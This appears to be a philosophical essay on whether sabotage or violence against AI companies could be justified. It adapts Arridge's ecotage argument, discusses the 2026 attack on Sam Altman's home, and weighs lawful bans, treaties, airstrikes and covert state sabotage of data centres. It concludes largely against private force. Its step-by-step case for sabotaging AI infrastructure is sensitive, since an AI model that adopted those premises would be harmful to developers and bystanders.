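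Stop AI's February blockade did almost no harm to bystanders, apart from taking up police time. The district attorney nevertheless accused the protesters of endangering public safety. A chained door can trap anyone inside during a fire, and a closed office may still have a guard or a cleaner in it, so the accusation has some basis, even if it sounds exaggerated for a sit-in. Protesters who only sit in a doorway, however, can get up and let people out.

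## The argument that destroying property can be defence

A sit-in leaves a company free to carry on once the police have cleared the door. Someone who destroys the company's equipment is trying to stop the work, whether or not this persuades anyone, so the arguments for civil disobedience don't cover it. The closest model in the philosophical literature concerns climate change. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, argues that ecotage, the intentional destruction of property for environmental ends, can be a form of self-defence or other-defence. His argument runs as follows:

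1. Runaway climate change will severely harm many present and future people.
2. Certain agents, such as oil companies, culpably and wrongly do things that contribute enormously to climate change.
3. So these "climate aggressors" are culpably and wrongly harming many people.
4. Aggressors who culpably and wrongly harm others make themselves liable to effective and proportionate defensive harm.
5. Victims, or people acting for them, may inflict that harm, other things equal.
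6. So climate aggressors are liable to such harm, and climate victims or people acting for them may inflict it, other things equal.
7. Destroying a climate aggressor's property can be a proportionate and effective way to halt or slow its damage to the climate.
8. So ecotage is justified, other things equal, in so far as it is effective and proportionate defence.

Steps 3 and 6 are intermediate conclusions, and the other steps before the last are premises. "Other things equal" stands for the philosophers' term *pro tanto*, which means that the justification is real but other considerations may outweigh it. Arridge doesn't claim that any actual act of ecotage was right.

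### How Arridge defends the premises

Arridge treats the first premise as obvious and spends longer on the companies' culpability. He counts a company as an agent in its own right because it makes decisions through its own procedures and because people hold companies responsible, both in law and in ordinary speech. Oil companies learned early that their products were warming the planet, and used the research to plan for drilling in a melting Arctic. They knew of cleaner alternatives and lobbied against laws that would have promoted them. Arridge answers the objection that the economic system left them little choice by arguing that they spend vast sums shaping that system, which makes them partly responsible for its constraints.

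If the companies are culpable, it is easy to show that they are liable. Ferzan, McMahan, Thomson and Quong disagree about whether a blameless person can be liable, but Arridge points out that they all accept that culpable wrongdoers are liable. He also sees no reason why only the victim should be permitted to act against someone who is liable. Defending someone else may have extra conditions, such as the victim's consent, but he thinks these only limit the permission.

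Most writers require defensive harm to be necessary. Arridge prefers the weaker requirement that it be effective, and supports this with a case called Feathered Foe. A victim can stop a culpable attacker with a hard blow, which she knows is almost certain to work. Tickling his cheek with a feather would also stop him, because he is very ticklish, but she has no way of knowing that. Arridge thinks she may hit him. He concludes that an aggressor can be liable to more harm than the least harmful successful defence would cause, because the victim's knowledge and her chance of success also matter. This helps the case for ecotage, since peaceful campaigning might do less harm but also be less likely to work.

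The usual necessity condition rules out a harmful defence only if a milder one would work about as well. In Feathered Foe, the feather wouldn't, judging by the victim's evidence, so the case doesn't show that the condition is too strict. If she knew both would work, she ought to use the feather. People who want to destroy property therefore still have to explain why milder methods wouldn't work about as well.

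Arridge has no doubt that ecotage can be proportionate, because damage to a pipeline is trivial beside the suffering of countless future people. He finds its effectiveness more controversial. In theory, he says, ecotage could work by directly stopping whatever the destroyed property was doing, and by making polluting projects a riskier investment, so that companies may build fewer of them. He says he can't settle whether it works in practice, which is a question for political science, history and economics.

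The direct effect of destroying property can be limited, as a 2017 case suggests. Two activists damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the American Midwest while it was under construction. Lai and Lim (2023) report in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* that the damage delayed the work by several weeks, at an alleged cost of more than $3 million. The pipeline opened later that year, and one of the activists was sentenced to eight years in prison.

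### What could still defeat the justification

Arridge ends with three considerations that could make an otherwise justified act of ecotage wrong. One is that the act might injure bystanders. He thinks care can sometimes reduce this risk to a permissible level, but that one can only judge this case by case.

Destroying property might also backfire by turning voters and governments against the whole climate movement. Arridge doubts this, because some historians and activists argue that the campaigns for women's suffrage and civil rights and against apartheid all relied on violence or a credible threat of it. Radicals can also make a movement's moderates look more reasonable. But those movements also had mass support and many peaceful members, so it is hard to tell how much the violence contributed.

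Finally, widespread ecotage might raise oil prices and hurt the world's poorest people. Arridge asks whether a saboteur is responsible for that, given how many government and market decisions come in between. This reply undermines his own case that ecotage is effective. Ecotage discourages investment only through investors' decisions, and if a saboteur is responsible for their foreseeable reactions, he is also responsible for a foreseeable rise in prices. Arridge's other reply, that a far greater benefit to future generations might outweigh a temporary harm to the poor, is more consistent. But it is a lesser-evil justification, which is supposed to be hard to satisfy when the people harmed have done nothing to become liable to harm.

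### Other arguments for uncivil resistance

Lai and Lim defend ecotage by considering whom a protest harms. In October 2019, climate activists climbed onto a train in east London during the morning rush hour and enraged the commuters on the platform. People who take public transport to work are among those least responsible for climate change, so they had good reason to resent the disruption. A coal company has no such reason to resent damage to its property, because it helped to create the problem and profits from it. Lai and Lim conclude that damaging a responsible company's property can be fairer than a civil protest that disrupts everyone. They add that harm should count for less the more responsible its victim is, so activists might sometimes have to try ecotage before civil disobedience.

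Like Arridge, they claim only that this justification holds when other things are equal. Applied to AI, their argument is a reason against blocking a bridge, but not against Stop AI's sit-in at OpenAI's closed office, which was nonviolent and aimed at the company. Activists who can choose a protest like that have no reason of fairness to destroy anything.

The duty to resist injustice that Delmas defends can also extend to uncivil methods. Arridge describes her as arguing that whether people should break the law civilly or uncivilly depends on what would best promote justice. Delmas relies partly on the duty to rescue, which applies whether or not anyone is to blame for the peril. An opponent of AI could therefore appeal to that duty without showing that developers are culpable, but it doesn't explain why the developers in particular should lose their property. In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*,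 Lai argues more generally that if civil disobedience is ever justified, some uncivil disobedience must be too.

Pasternak (2026), in *Three Readings of Violent Protests*, considers violent protests such as those that followed the police killing of a teenager, Nahel Merzouk, near Paris in 2023. She thinks they are best understood as "protective harm". The protesters are trying to make future attacks less likely, rather than fending off one in progress, by drawing attention to police brutality and making the state face consequences for it. This is closer to the AI case than ordinary self-defence is, since opponents of AI also want to prevent something that hasn't happened yet.

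Pasternak's argument is meant for marginalised people who have little chance of influencing politics peacefully. In an earlier article, summarised in Diversity Reading List's *Political Rioting*, she argued that rioting could meet the conditions of defensive harm in circumstances close to those in some real democracies. She now concedes that the evidence may show that violent protest is hardly ever justified in liberal democracies, because it may be neither necessary nor effective. *Privileged Citizens and the Right to Riot* (Carnes, 2024) notes that Pasternak would allow only oppressed citizens to riot, and argues that privileged citizens may sometimes join them in solidarity. Pasternak's restriction is hard to apply to a danger that threatens everyone equally. Many opponents of AI development are also educated people who can sue companies and testify to legislators, so they can't easily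 claim that they have no peaceful way to influence politics.

People outside the countries where the leading companies work can more plausibly say that they lack political influence. The philosopher Simon Caney defends a right to resist global injustice, which according to Arridge rests partly on the permission to use defensive harm. That right might support someone in Nigeria who has no vote on American AI policy, although she would still have to show that her actions were likely to reduce the danger.

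### Flanigan's objection

Flanigan, in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, accepts that people may in principle defend themselves against a state that wrongs them. He argues that political violence seldom meets the conditions of self-defence, for several reasons:

- **Prudence:** the state can answer resistance with greater force, so victims who fight back often end up worse off.
- **Necessity:** this condition forbids violence that is too weak to work as well as violence that is more than enough, and most people who fight the state have no realistic chance of success.
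- **Proportionality:** resisting a wrongful arrest by an armed officer may require killing her, which is usually worse than the arrest.
- **Liability:** the people within reach are often the least responsible. An innocent woman on death row might be able to escape only by killing a guard who has no idea that she is innocent.

Arridge replies in a footnote that his arguments show that ecotage can satisfy the conditions on effectiveness and proportionality. But Flanigan's claim is that political violence rarely satisfies them, which is compatible with its sometimes doing so. Arridge could also have pointed out that Flanigan is discussing violence against the state, and that a company has no army of its own. Damage to a company's property also falls mainly on the company, so it needn't involve killing anyone, let alone an unwitting guard. But the police would protect the company and its insurers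 might pay for repairs, so Flanigan's doubts about success still apply.

Flanigan still thinks that violent protest can be a fitting way to express rejection of a serious wrong, even if it achieves nothing else. In his example, a schoolboy who can't stop a bully from taking his lunch money may kick the bully in the shin. Pasternak objects that it is unclear what message a violent crowd is expressing, or why the message requires violence. She also suspects that a "fitting" response is just one that gives wrongdoers what they deserve.

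Even if Flanigan is right, his view gives little support to sabotaging AI companies. It concerns victims whose oppressor has also cut off every effective way to resist, whereas opponents of AI development can still appeal to courts and legislatures. If they fear extinction, they also have more reason to use a method that might prevent it than to make a gesture that saves nobody.

### Replacing emissions with AI

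Neither Arridge nor Lai and Lim discuss AI, so nobody can cite their papers as endorsements of sabotage against AI companies. Writers on national strategy have discussed governments sabotaging one another's AI projects, but a state may have authority that activists lack. The table replaces emissions with AI development at each step of Arridge's argument.

| Arridge's step | The AI version | How well it transfers |
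|---|---|---|
| 1. Climate change will severely harm many people | Advanced AI may kill everyone | Weaker, because the probability is in dispute |
| 2. Some companies culpably and wrongly contribute to it | Some AI companies culpably and wrongly contribute to the risk | Weaker, because some developers may have a justification or excuse |
| 3. So they are culpably and wrongly harming people | So they are culpably and wrongly endangering people | Weaker, because the harm may never happen |
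| 4. Culpable aggressors are liable to effective, proportionate harm | The same | Sound for actual harm, disputed for risk alone |
| 5. Victims and people acting for them may inflict it | The same | Unchanged, though many of those defended may object |
| 6. So climate aggressors are liable, and others may act | So AI companies are liable, and others may act | No stronger than the steps it depends on |
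| 7. Destroying their property can be effective and proportionate | The same, for AI companies | Much weaker on effectiveness |
| 8. So ecotage is justified in so far as it meets these conditions | So sabotage of AI development is justified in so far as it meets them | Little reason to think that it does meet them |

The first difference between the climate and AI cases, which affects the rest of the argument, is that climate change is already happening while extinction from AI is still only a forecast. Burning oil adds carbon dioxide to the air, and scientists can measure both the gas and the warming it causes, though there is plenty of uncertainty about how bad climate change will be. Someone who sabotages AI development might well be destroying the property of people who were never going to kill anyone.

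The AI version of the argument therefore has to replace Arridge's word "harming" with "endangering", and his claim that all the main theories agree about culpable aggressors is no longer enough to support it. It also needs a right against risk itself, or another premise that serves the same purpose.

Culpability is also harder to establish. Like Arridge's oil companies, the leading AI companies know about the danger and continue anyway, but they can argue that stopping would leave the field to someone more careless. Arridge's answer to the oil companies partly applies here too, since a company that helped start a race can't blame its conduct entirely on the race.

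Treating the company as the agent is more helpful to the argument. Engineers in the same firm may view the risk very differently, and a saboteur can't know which of them are indifferent to it. If the company itself is liable, destroying its property doesn't require judging each employee. People would still bear the losses, including investors with no say in the company's decisions.

Applying the argument to AI weakens its effectiveness step most. Closing a pipeline stops some oil from flowing for a time, but delaying one AI project may barely change the total risk of extinction. Threats to equipment might discourage investors, as Arridge suggests for oil, but they might also make companies more secretive, which would make their work harder for regulators and independent safety testers to monitor.

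Sabotage could even increase the danger. A company may use the same equipment to train its systems and to test their safety. After an interruption, it might skip some tests to catch up. If the saboteurs hit the most careful company, they would give its rivals a lead. Arridge's examples don't raise quite the same problem, because damaging one oil company's pipeline doesn't make another company's oil more dangerous.

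The risk to bystanders also looks different, because staff and security guards may be on the premises and hospitals or emergency services may depend on the targeted computers. An attack on property can therefore still harm people. It also might not be the last attack, because if the companies replaced what they had lost, activists who expected everyone to die would have the same reason to do something more destructive.

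Only the proportionality step seems to become easier, since any damage to equipment is minor compared with human extinction. But the comparison assumes that the sabotage would prevent extinction. Lai and Lim deny that people who wrongly think solar panels damage the environment have a right to destroy solar farms. If the AI developers' critics are wrong about the danger, sabotage would resemble that case, and it would also delay medicines or other benefits that the systems might have brought.

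### Acting for the developers' own sake

A saboteur might say that she is also protecting the developers, since they would die with everyone else. The nearest argument in the literature is in Brownlee's *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker* (2019). Brownlee thinks that committing a terrible wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, because wellbeing depends partly on being morally decent. So people owe it to an attacker, as well as to his victim, to prevent an unjustified killing when they can do so without seriously injuring him. If only disabling or lethal force would work, they may use it for his sake, but they don't have to.

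In one of Brownlee's cases, Ali, who is suicidal, knows that Bo is about to attack her without justification. She could easily stop him without seriously harming him, but she lets him kill her because she wants to die. Brownlee thinks Ali wrongs Bo by allowing him to become a killer, whether or not he is to blame for the attack. This would make her view attractive to someone who wanted to stop an accepting or sceptical developer. Destroying equipment needn't injure a developer either, so it might seem that others owe it to him to do so.

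But Brownlee limits her argument to sudden crises in which force is needed to prevent an unjustified killing. She says it doesn't extend to a carer who slowly lets a dependent person die through neglect, because force would be neither necessary nor sufficient to protect the victim or help the carer. She also thinks it is wrong to intervene while an attacker is still forming his intention, partly because people can't know enough at that stage. AI development takes years, most of the people doing it don't intend to kill anyone, and it may harm nobody. If a developer is in fact justified, force wouldn't save them from committing a moral wrong.

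Brownlee also doesn't justify protecting attackers on the ground that they would otherwise die. She comes closest in a short discussion of intervening, without lethal force, to stop people from unjustifiably killing themselves. Her argument seems to support such intervention, but she notes that followers of Kant disagree about whether suicide violates a duty to oneself, and she doesn't pursue the question. AI developers aren't suicidal in any case. They are taking a risk with their own lives that they consider worthwhile, and people usually let adults do that, even when the risk is foolish. This risk is other people's business because their lives are at stake too.

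Developers would die too, and this does weaken one complaint they might make. If a system would have killed everyone and destroying it prevented this, its owners lost some property but kept their lives, much like a man whose neighbour breaks his window to save him from a gas leak. But unlike a man who doesn't know about the leak, the developers have assessed the risk themselves and object to the intervention. If they are right that the system is safe, their property was destroyed without saving anyone.

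## The case for leaving force to lawful authority

Arridge defends damage to property, not attacks on people. But before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan there. Neither incident hurt anyone.

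A Texas man allegedly travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The more serious state charges include two counts of attempted murder, arson and several other felonies, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). Newsday (2026) put the possible state sentences at 19 years to life.

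He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In June the police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. On 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors would have to show enough evidence for a trial. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The law presumes him innocent unless a court convicts him.

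We can condemn what the prosecutors describe without a theory of authority. A fire at a house endangers everyone asleep in it, and a fire at an office endangers guards and cleaners, who are not liable to defensive harm on any plausible account. Psychosis might excuse the attacker, which would reduce his blame but not make the attack permissible. Authority matters more in a hypothetical case where a private person avoids all these mistakes, because he might still lack something that a police officer has.

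The main protest groups condemned the attack. PauseAI, which campaigns by lawful means for a halt to the most advanced AI development, rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, and moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message. Stop AI's account, reported in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), was that the suspect joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after the group told him it would.

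Altman wrote that he sympathised with some of the opposition to technology but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some critics blamed the rhetoric more directly. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who follows both protest groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. She may be right about a few of them, but the heads of AI companies talk about extinction too, and the public can't decide what to do about a danger that nobody is allowed to describe. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, instead warned Goldman that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment and sometimes violence. PauseAI likewise argues that desperate people would act alone without peaceful movements, though it has an obvious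 interest in saying so that Lubrano lacks.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence would be immoral even if it were effective. Many people who fear extinction agree with him but also want governments to ban dangerous AI. A ban relies on force too, because the police will eventually confront anyone who keeps defying it. So people who hold both views need to explain why a state may threaten force when a private person may not.

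In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that ordinary people are right to feel safer around someone who calls for a law than around someone who calls for street violence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and has argued for many years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He grants that every law, including tax law, ultimately depends on the threat of violence. But where the law works well, people can find out in advance what will lead to force, and only a few authorities use it, such as the country, the state and the city. Someone who thinks a tax is unjust can pay it and be confident that nobody will shoot him. Private violence could come from anyone, for any reason, so nobody can be sure of avoiding it by behaving in a particular way.

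The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had developed a similar idea in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He listed eight requirements for governing by law, including that rules be public, clear, reasonably stable and possible to obey, that they not punish people retroactively, and that officials follow them. Fuller thought that a ruler who completely fails to meet any one of these has made no law at all, rather than bad law.

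A private attack on a developer fails most of these requirements. If training a powerful AI system is legal, the attacker penalizes someone who broke no rule. The developer also can't tell what would satisfy the next attacker, who might want him to slow down, resign or close the company. A law banning such training from next January would also threaten the developer with force, but he could avoid that force by obeying.

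This argument doesn't depend on how large the risk from AI is, so people on both sides of that dispute can accept it, and both benefit from it. If people who fear AI may use force on their own judgement, then people who think a ban will kill their children by delaying a cure may use force against the legislators who passed it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed an unpopular data centre. Whatever the motive was, officials who expect gunfire can't weigh the arguments about AI freely.

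The argument doesn't rule out all private force, though. A woman who pushes an armed intruder down the stairs acts under a public rule that permits self-defence, and the intruder could have avoided being pushed by staying out of her house. The relevant distinction is between force that follows public rules and force that doesn't, which only roughly matches the one between state and private force.

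### When the state is lawless or does nothing

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay made much the same point. The reader agreed that predictable enforcement is better than vigilantism, but argued that states can enforce their rules capriciously and that private people can enforce rules predictably. When Parliament went to war with Charles I in 1642, the reader argued, its force was legitimate because Parliament was faithful to norms that the king was violating, not because it was already part of the state.

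Parliament is a poor example of private force. It was a centuries-old institution with a recognised role in approving taxes, and it raised its army by published ordinance. But it did not keep to the law. In December 1648 the army expelled the members who wanted to negotiate with Charles I, and the remaining members set up a court to try him, without the agreement of the House of Lords. At his trial he demanded to know what lawful authority they had to bring him there, and they had no good answer. Other readers raised the American Revolution, but the colonists had also set up a representative body, the Continental Congress, several months before the fighting began.

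These cases show that force against a lawless government can sometimes be legitimate. But they involve public bodies with many members, established procedures and some claim to speak for others. Yudkowsky could accept the use of force in these cases and still reject it by a lone attacker, who has none of these.

A harder case arises when the law is orderly but does nothing about a serious danger. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke wrote that a man may kill a thief who attacks him on the road for his coat, but may only go to court against a thief who has already stolen everything he owns. During the robbery there is no time to appeal to a judge, and no judge can compensate a man for losing his life.

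The risk of extinction resembles the robbery because nobody could repair the loss, but people have had years to appeal to courts and legislatures, as with the completed theft. Some officials have begun to act. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* asks a court to penalise OpenAI over the July 2026 hack by its agents. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The lawsuit is about hacking rather than extinction, and even if California wins, the court might only order better safeguards.

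Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years may reasonably think that this is far too slow. But a legislature that has heard the evidence and declined to pass a ban has not broken down in the way Locke had in mind. His exception is for people whom the law can't protect in time, and it doesn't extend to people who have failed to persuade lawmakers. If a government hid the evidence or jailed everyone who discussed it, opponents of AI would have a much better claim that they had no judge to appeal to. Heavy lobbying by AI companies is grounds for a weaker complaint of the same kind, and campaigners can lobby too, though with less money.

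### Whether a private defender needs authority

Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that only a ruler may wage war, partly because a private person can take his complaint to a court. Cécile Fabre and Uwe Steinhoff both deny that war requires a ruler's authority. In *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), Fabre bases the right to wage war on the rights of individuals, who may defend themselves and one another against serious violations. If only states could authorise defence, people whose own government was attacking them would have no right to fight back collectively, even though they need it most. Steinhoff argues in *On the Ethics of War and Terrorism* (2007) that even a single person can have whatever authority war requires.

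Fabre and Steinhoff's view is plausible for cases like Murder, since nobody thinks a bystander needs a warrant to knock away a killer's gun. But it answers only one objection to private force. A private defender must still show that the people he harms are liable (or that he has a lesser-evil justification), that the harm is proportionate and necessary, and that it has some chance of working. A person can therefore agree with Fabre and Steinhoff about authority and still think that no private attack on an AI developer would be justified.

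Public authority can also matter because of how officials reach their decisions. Suppose a man may have caught a deadly infection. A public health officer may be allowed to confine him at home for two weeks, under rules that let him see the evidence, appeal to a judge and claim lost wages. His neighbour may not lock him in a cellar for two weeks, even if she and the officer estimate the danger to be the same. She might be the better doctor, but the man can't challenge her decision, and nobody has checked it.

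AI risk is much more like the infection than like an armed attack. The danger is probabilistic, the evidence is technical and disputed, and there is time for a hearing. So even if Fabre and Steinhoff are right that emergencies require no special authority, their view gives little support to private force against a developer, except perhaps in an emergency so obvious that no reasonable person could doubt it, when the police would presumably act too.

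Christopher Finlay, who has written on non-state violence, thinks that a group needs some claim to represent the people in whose name it fights, partly because starting a conflict exposes those people to dangers such as reprisals and emergency laws. The African National Congress could make such a claim when it turned to sabotage in 1961, because it had a mass following among South Africans whom the law barred from voting. Opponents of AI have no comparable mandate for violence. The groups that people have joined to oppose AI development forbid violence, so someone who commits it for the cause can't claim to represent even those groups.

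### If the people defended refuse

Defending someone who competently refuses help is widely thought to be wrong. If a thug attacked a pacifist who would rather be beaten than have anyone shot for her sake, a passer-by who shot the thug would be ignoring her authority over her own defence. Jonathan Parry starts from this judgement in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017) and asks how it applies to groups whose members disagree.

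Now suppose the thug is attacking ten people, nine of whom are pacifists, and the tenth wants help. The nine can refuse defence for themselves, but they can't give up the tenth person's right to it. A natural solution is not to count the benefit to people who refuse it, so the passer-by may use only as much force as defending one person would justify.

Even if most people exposed to AI risk reject violence done in their name, their objection limits force less than one might expect. If only one person in a hundred wanted it, that would still leave 80 million people whose lives could count in its favour. Someone who fears for her own life also doesn't need a majority's permission to defend herself. Majority opposition is therefore not enough to show that private force is wrong.

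Their opposition still matters in two ways. An attacker can't claim to act for humanity if most of humanity has told him not to. He also can't justify the costs he imposes on people who refuse his help by pointing to how they would benefit. Those costs could include lost medicines, a political crackdown, or greater danger from AI if the attack backfires. In the case of the ten victims, the passer-by can aim at the thug and leave the nine pacifists no worse off, but nobody can change the course of AI development only for the people who want it changed.

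An attacker might reply that people who reject violence may not understand how much danger they are in. A man who waves away help because he thinks the gun is a toy has not validly refused it. But the heads of AI companies have warned of the danger publicly, and someone can believe them and still reject violence. A developer could use the same argument to say that the public would consent to the risk if it understood the benefits. Neither the attacker nor the developer may treat people's disagreement as proof that they don't understand.

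Many people have never considered whether they want violence used to protect them from AI, and small children can't. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient presume consent because nearly everyone would want to be saved. Nearly everyone also wants to survive AI, but an attacker would have to presume that they want the violence too, which is much less likely.

### The unilateralist's curse

A sincere and careful person has another reason not to act alone, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people can each take the same action without the others, and each will take it if he thinks it would do more good than harm. Then the person who most overestimates the action's value in effect decides for everyone.

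Imagine that an attack on an AI company would in fact raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point, because the company would become more secretive and governments would stop listening to people who warn about AI. Five people estimate the effect independently:

| Person | Estimated effect on the chance of extinction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up 4 points | Refrains |
| B | Up 2 points | Refrains |
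| C | Up 1 point | Refrains |
| D | No change | Refrains |
| E | Down 2 points | Attacks |

The average of the five estimates is exactly right, and four of the five people make the right decision. The attack still happens because E acts on E's estimate alone.

A harmful attack becomes more likely as more people consider acting, even if each of them is very likely to judge correctly. Suppose that each person has a 2% chance of making a mistake as bad as E's. If *n* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them mistakenly attacks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten people and 87% for a hundred.

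Real opponents of AI don't judge independently. They read many of the same books and talk to each other, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they were always either all wrong together or all right, the chance of an attack would stay at 2% however many of them there were, but nobody could correct the others.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies. People can discuss their evidence before anyone acts, defer to the group's judgement, or treat being alone in their view as a reason to doubt it. If E learns that A, B, C and D share her fear of extinction but none of them thinks an attack would make extinction less likely, she should suspect that she is wrong about the attack.

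E might answer that the others are only afraid of prison. That may be true of some, but it doesn't explain why prominent writers who fear extinction argue at length that violence would damage their cause. Yudkowsky also argues that private violence wouldn't stop AI development, because other researchers and companies would carry on.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to AI companies. If ten companies can each build a dangerous system, and each will do so if it thinks the benefits exceed the risk, then the most optimistic company decides for everyone, even if the other nine hold back. The curse is therefore a reason to make decisions about AI collectively, and it counts against leaving them to developers as much as it counts against private attacks.

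### A ban within one country

The most familiar way to make such a decision is for a national legislature to pass a law. The state could then license large data centres, inspect them, fine companies that broke the rules and send the police to seize equipment if the fines didn't work. Yudkowsky wants the head of an AI company to have one more rule to obey, and to face force only from the governments that could already use it against him.

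A state can act on weaker grounds than a private defender. Police may stop a driver for doing 80 miles an hour in a residential street, even though he will probably hurt nobody, but a resident may not shoot out his tyres. The state can start with a ticket, and it seldom has to go much further because resisting the state is nearly hopeless. A law against dangerous AI training wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a particular developer was indifferent to the risk, accepted it or was sceptical of it. A sceptical developer could obey the law even if he thought it was foolish.

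If the risk from AI turned out to be negligible, a ban would have delayed useful medicines for no good reason. But companies could challenge the ban in court, and a later legislature could repeal it. This makes a mistaken ban easier to correct than a mistaken attack, although a repeal can't help patients who died in the meantime.

A national ban's chief weakness is that it doesn't apply abroad. When some politicians asked Yudkowsky about a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligent system could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre in another country. He says they later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar laws. This rule could slow development elsewhere, but it couldn't stop a country that made its own chips or smuggled them in.

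### Enforcing a treaty

Yudkowsky therefore wants a treaty that covers every country. It would confine the specialised chips needed for the largest AI systems to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This is consistent with his opposition to private violence, because he was describing force used by governments, under a published rule, after diplomacy had failed. Critics have nonetheless accused him of inciting terrorism.

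Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he says may have about 50 nuclear weapons. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data centre, the United States and China would tell it to shut the data centre down. If it refused, they would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, and he doesn't think fear of one should stop the strike.

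Such a strike is less predictable and harder to avoid than tax collection, and Yudkowsky's comparison of the two treats a country as a single taxpayer. The North Korean government could avoid the strike by obeying, but a technician it had ordered to work at the site could not, and neither could people in South Korea who might die in the retaliation.

He is right that a warning must be clear, but clarity may not be enough, because a government can understand a threat and still think it is a bluff. He mentions the theory that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook British diplomatic language for weakness. Yet Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Hitler's foreign minister assured him that the British would not fight.

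A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so members could agree to inspections and penalties for themselves but couldn't give themselves a right to bomb an outsider. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states, with two main exceptions: self-defence against an armed attack and authorisation by the Security Council. Authorisation requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A strike on North Korea that the Council had authorised could be lawful even if North Korea had never signed the treaty.

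Yudkowsky points to nuclear weapons as proof that countries can control a dangerous technology without a world dictatorship. That precedent supports a treaty better than airstrikes. Most countries have stayed non-nuclear because of inspections, alliances, bargains and sanctions. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions but never authorised an attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop it from producing material for weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack.

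A secret data centre would also be hard to identify with confidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly to remove stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist. They had far more resources for checking their evidence than any private attacker would. A treaty organisation with its own inspectors could reduce the risk of such a mistake, if governments waited for its findings.

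### Sabotage between rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to threaten one another even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that if one country tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, others will have reason to disable its projects, starting with covert methods. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope that fear of sabotage will discourage a reckless race.

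Although the saboteurs would be governments, their sabotage would have little in common with the lawful force that Yudkowsky defends. Covert sabotage follows no public rule, and the engineers it harms may never learn who was responsible or what would make it stop. The saboteur is also judging its own case, since it may want to slow a rival's project mainly so that its own can catch up. Governments could make their threats more predictable by publishing the conditions under which they would act, but no independent body would decide whether a rival had met those conditions.

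A government that attacked without the Security Council's approval would probably claim self-defence. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces destroyed it in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The UN Charter refers to cases where an armed attack "occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether it still allows a state to strike first when Webster's test is met. Few think it allows an attack on a threat that might develop later.

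Training an AI system fails that test on most views, because it is not an armed attack, the government that permits it may have no hostile intentions, and the catastrophe may never happen. The case for self-defence would be stronger if a rival were about to use a finished system to disable another country's defences.

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible test of whether a terrorist attack is imminent. A state would also consider the attack's likely scale and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Those considerations would favour acting early if AI could become uncontrollable without warning. But they would also favour acting early against many other imagined dangers, so critics worry that such tests remove the limit on preventive war.

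The International Court of Justice said in 1997 that a peril could count as imminent, however far off it was, if it was already certain to occur. It said this while rejecting Hungary's claim that environmental dangers justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed to by treaty. Nobody has shown that extinction from AI is certain. The ruling also concerned breaking a treaty, and the same plea can't excuse an act of aggression.

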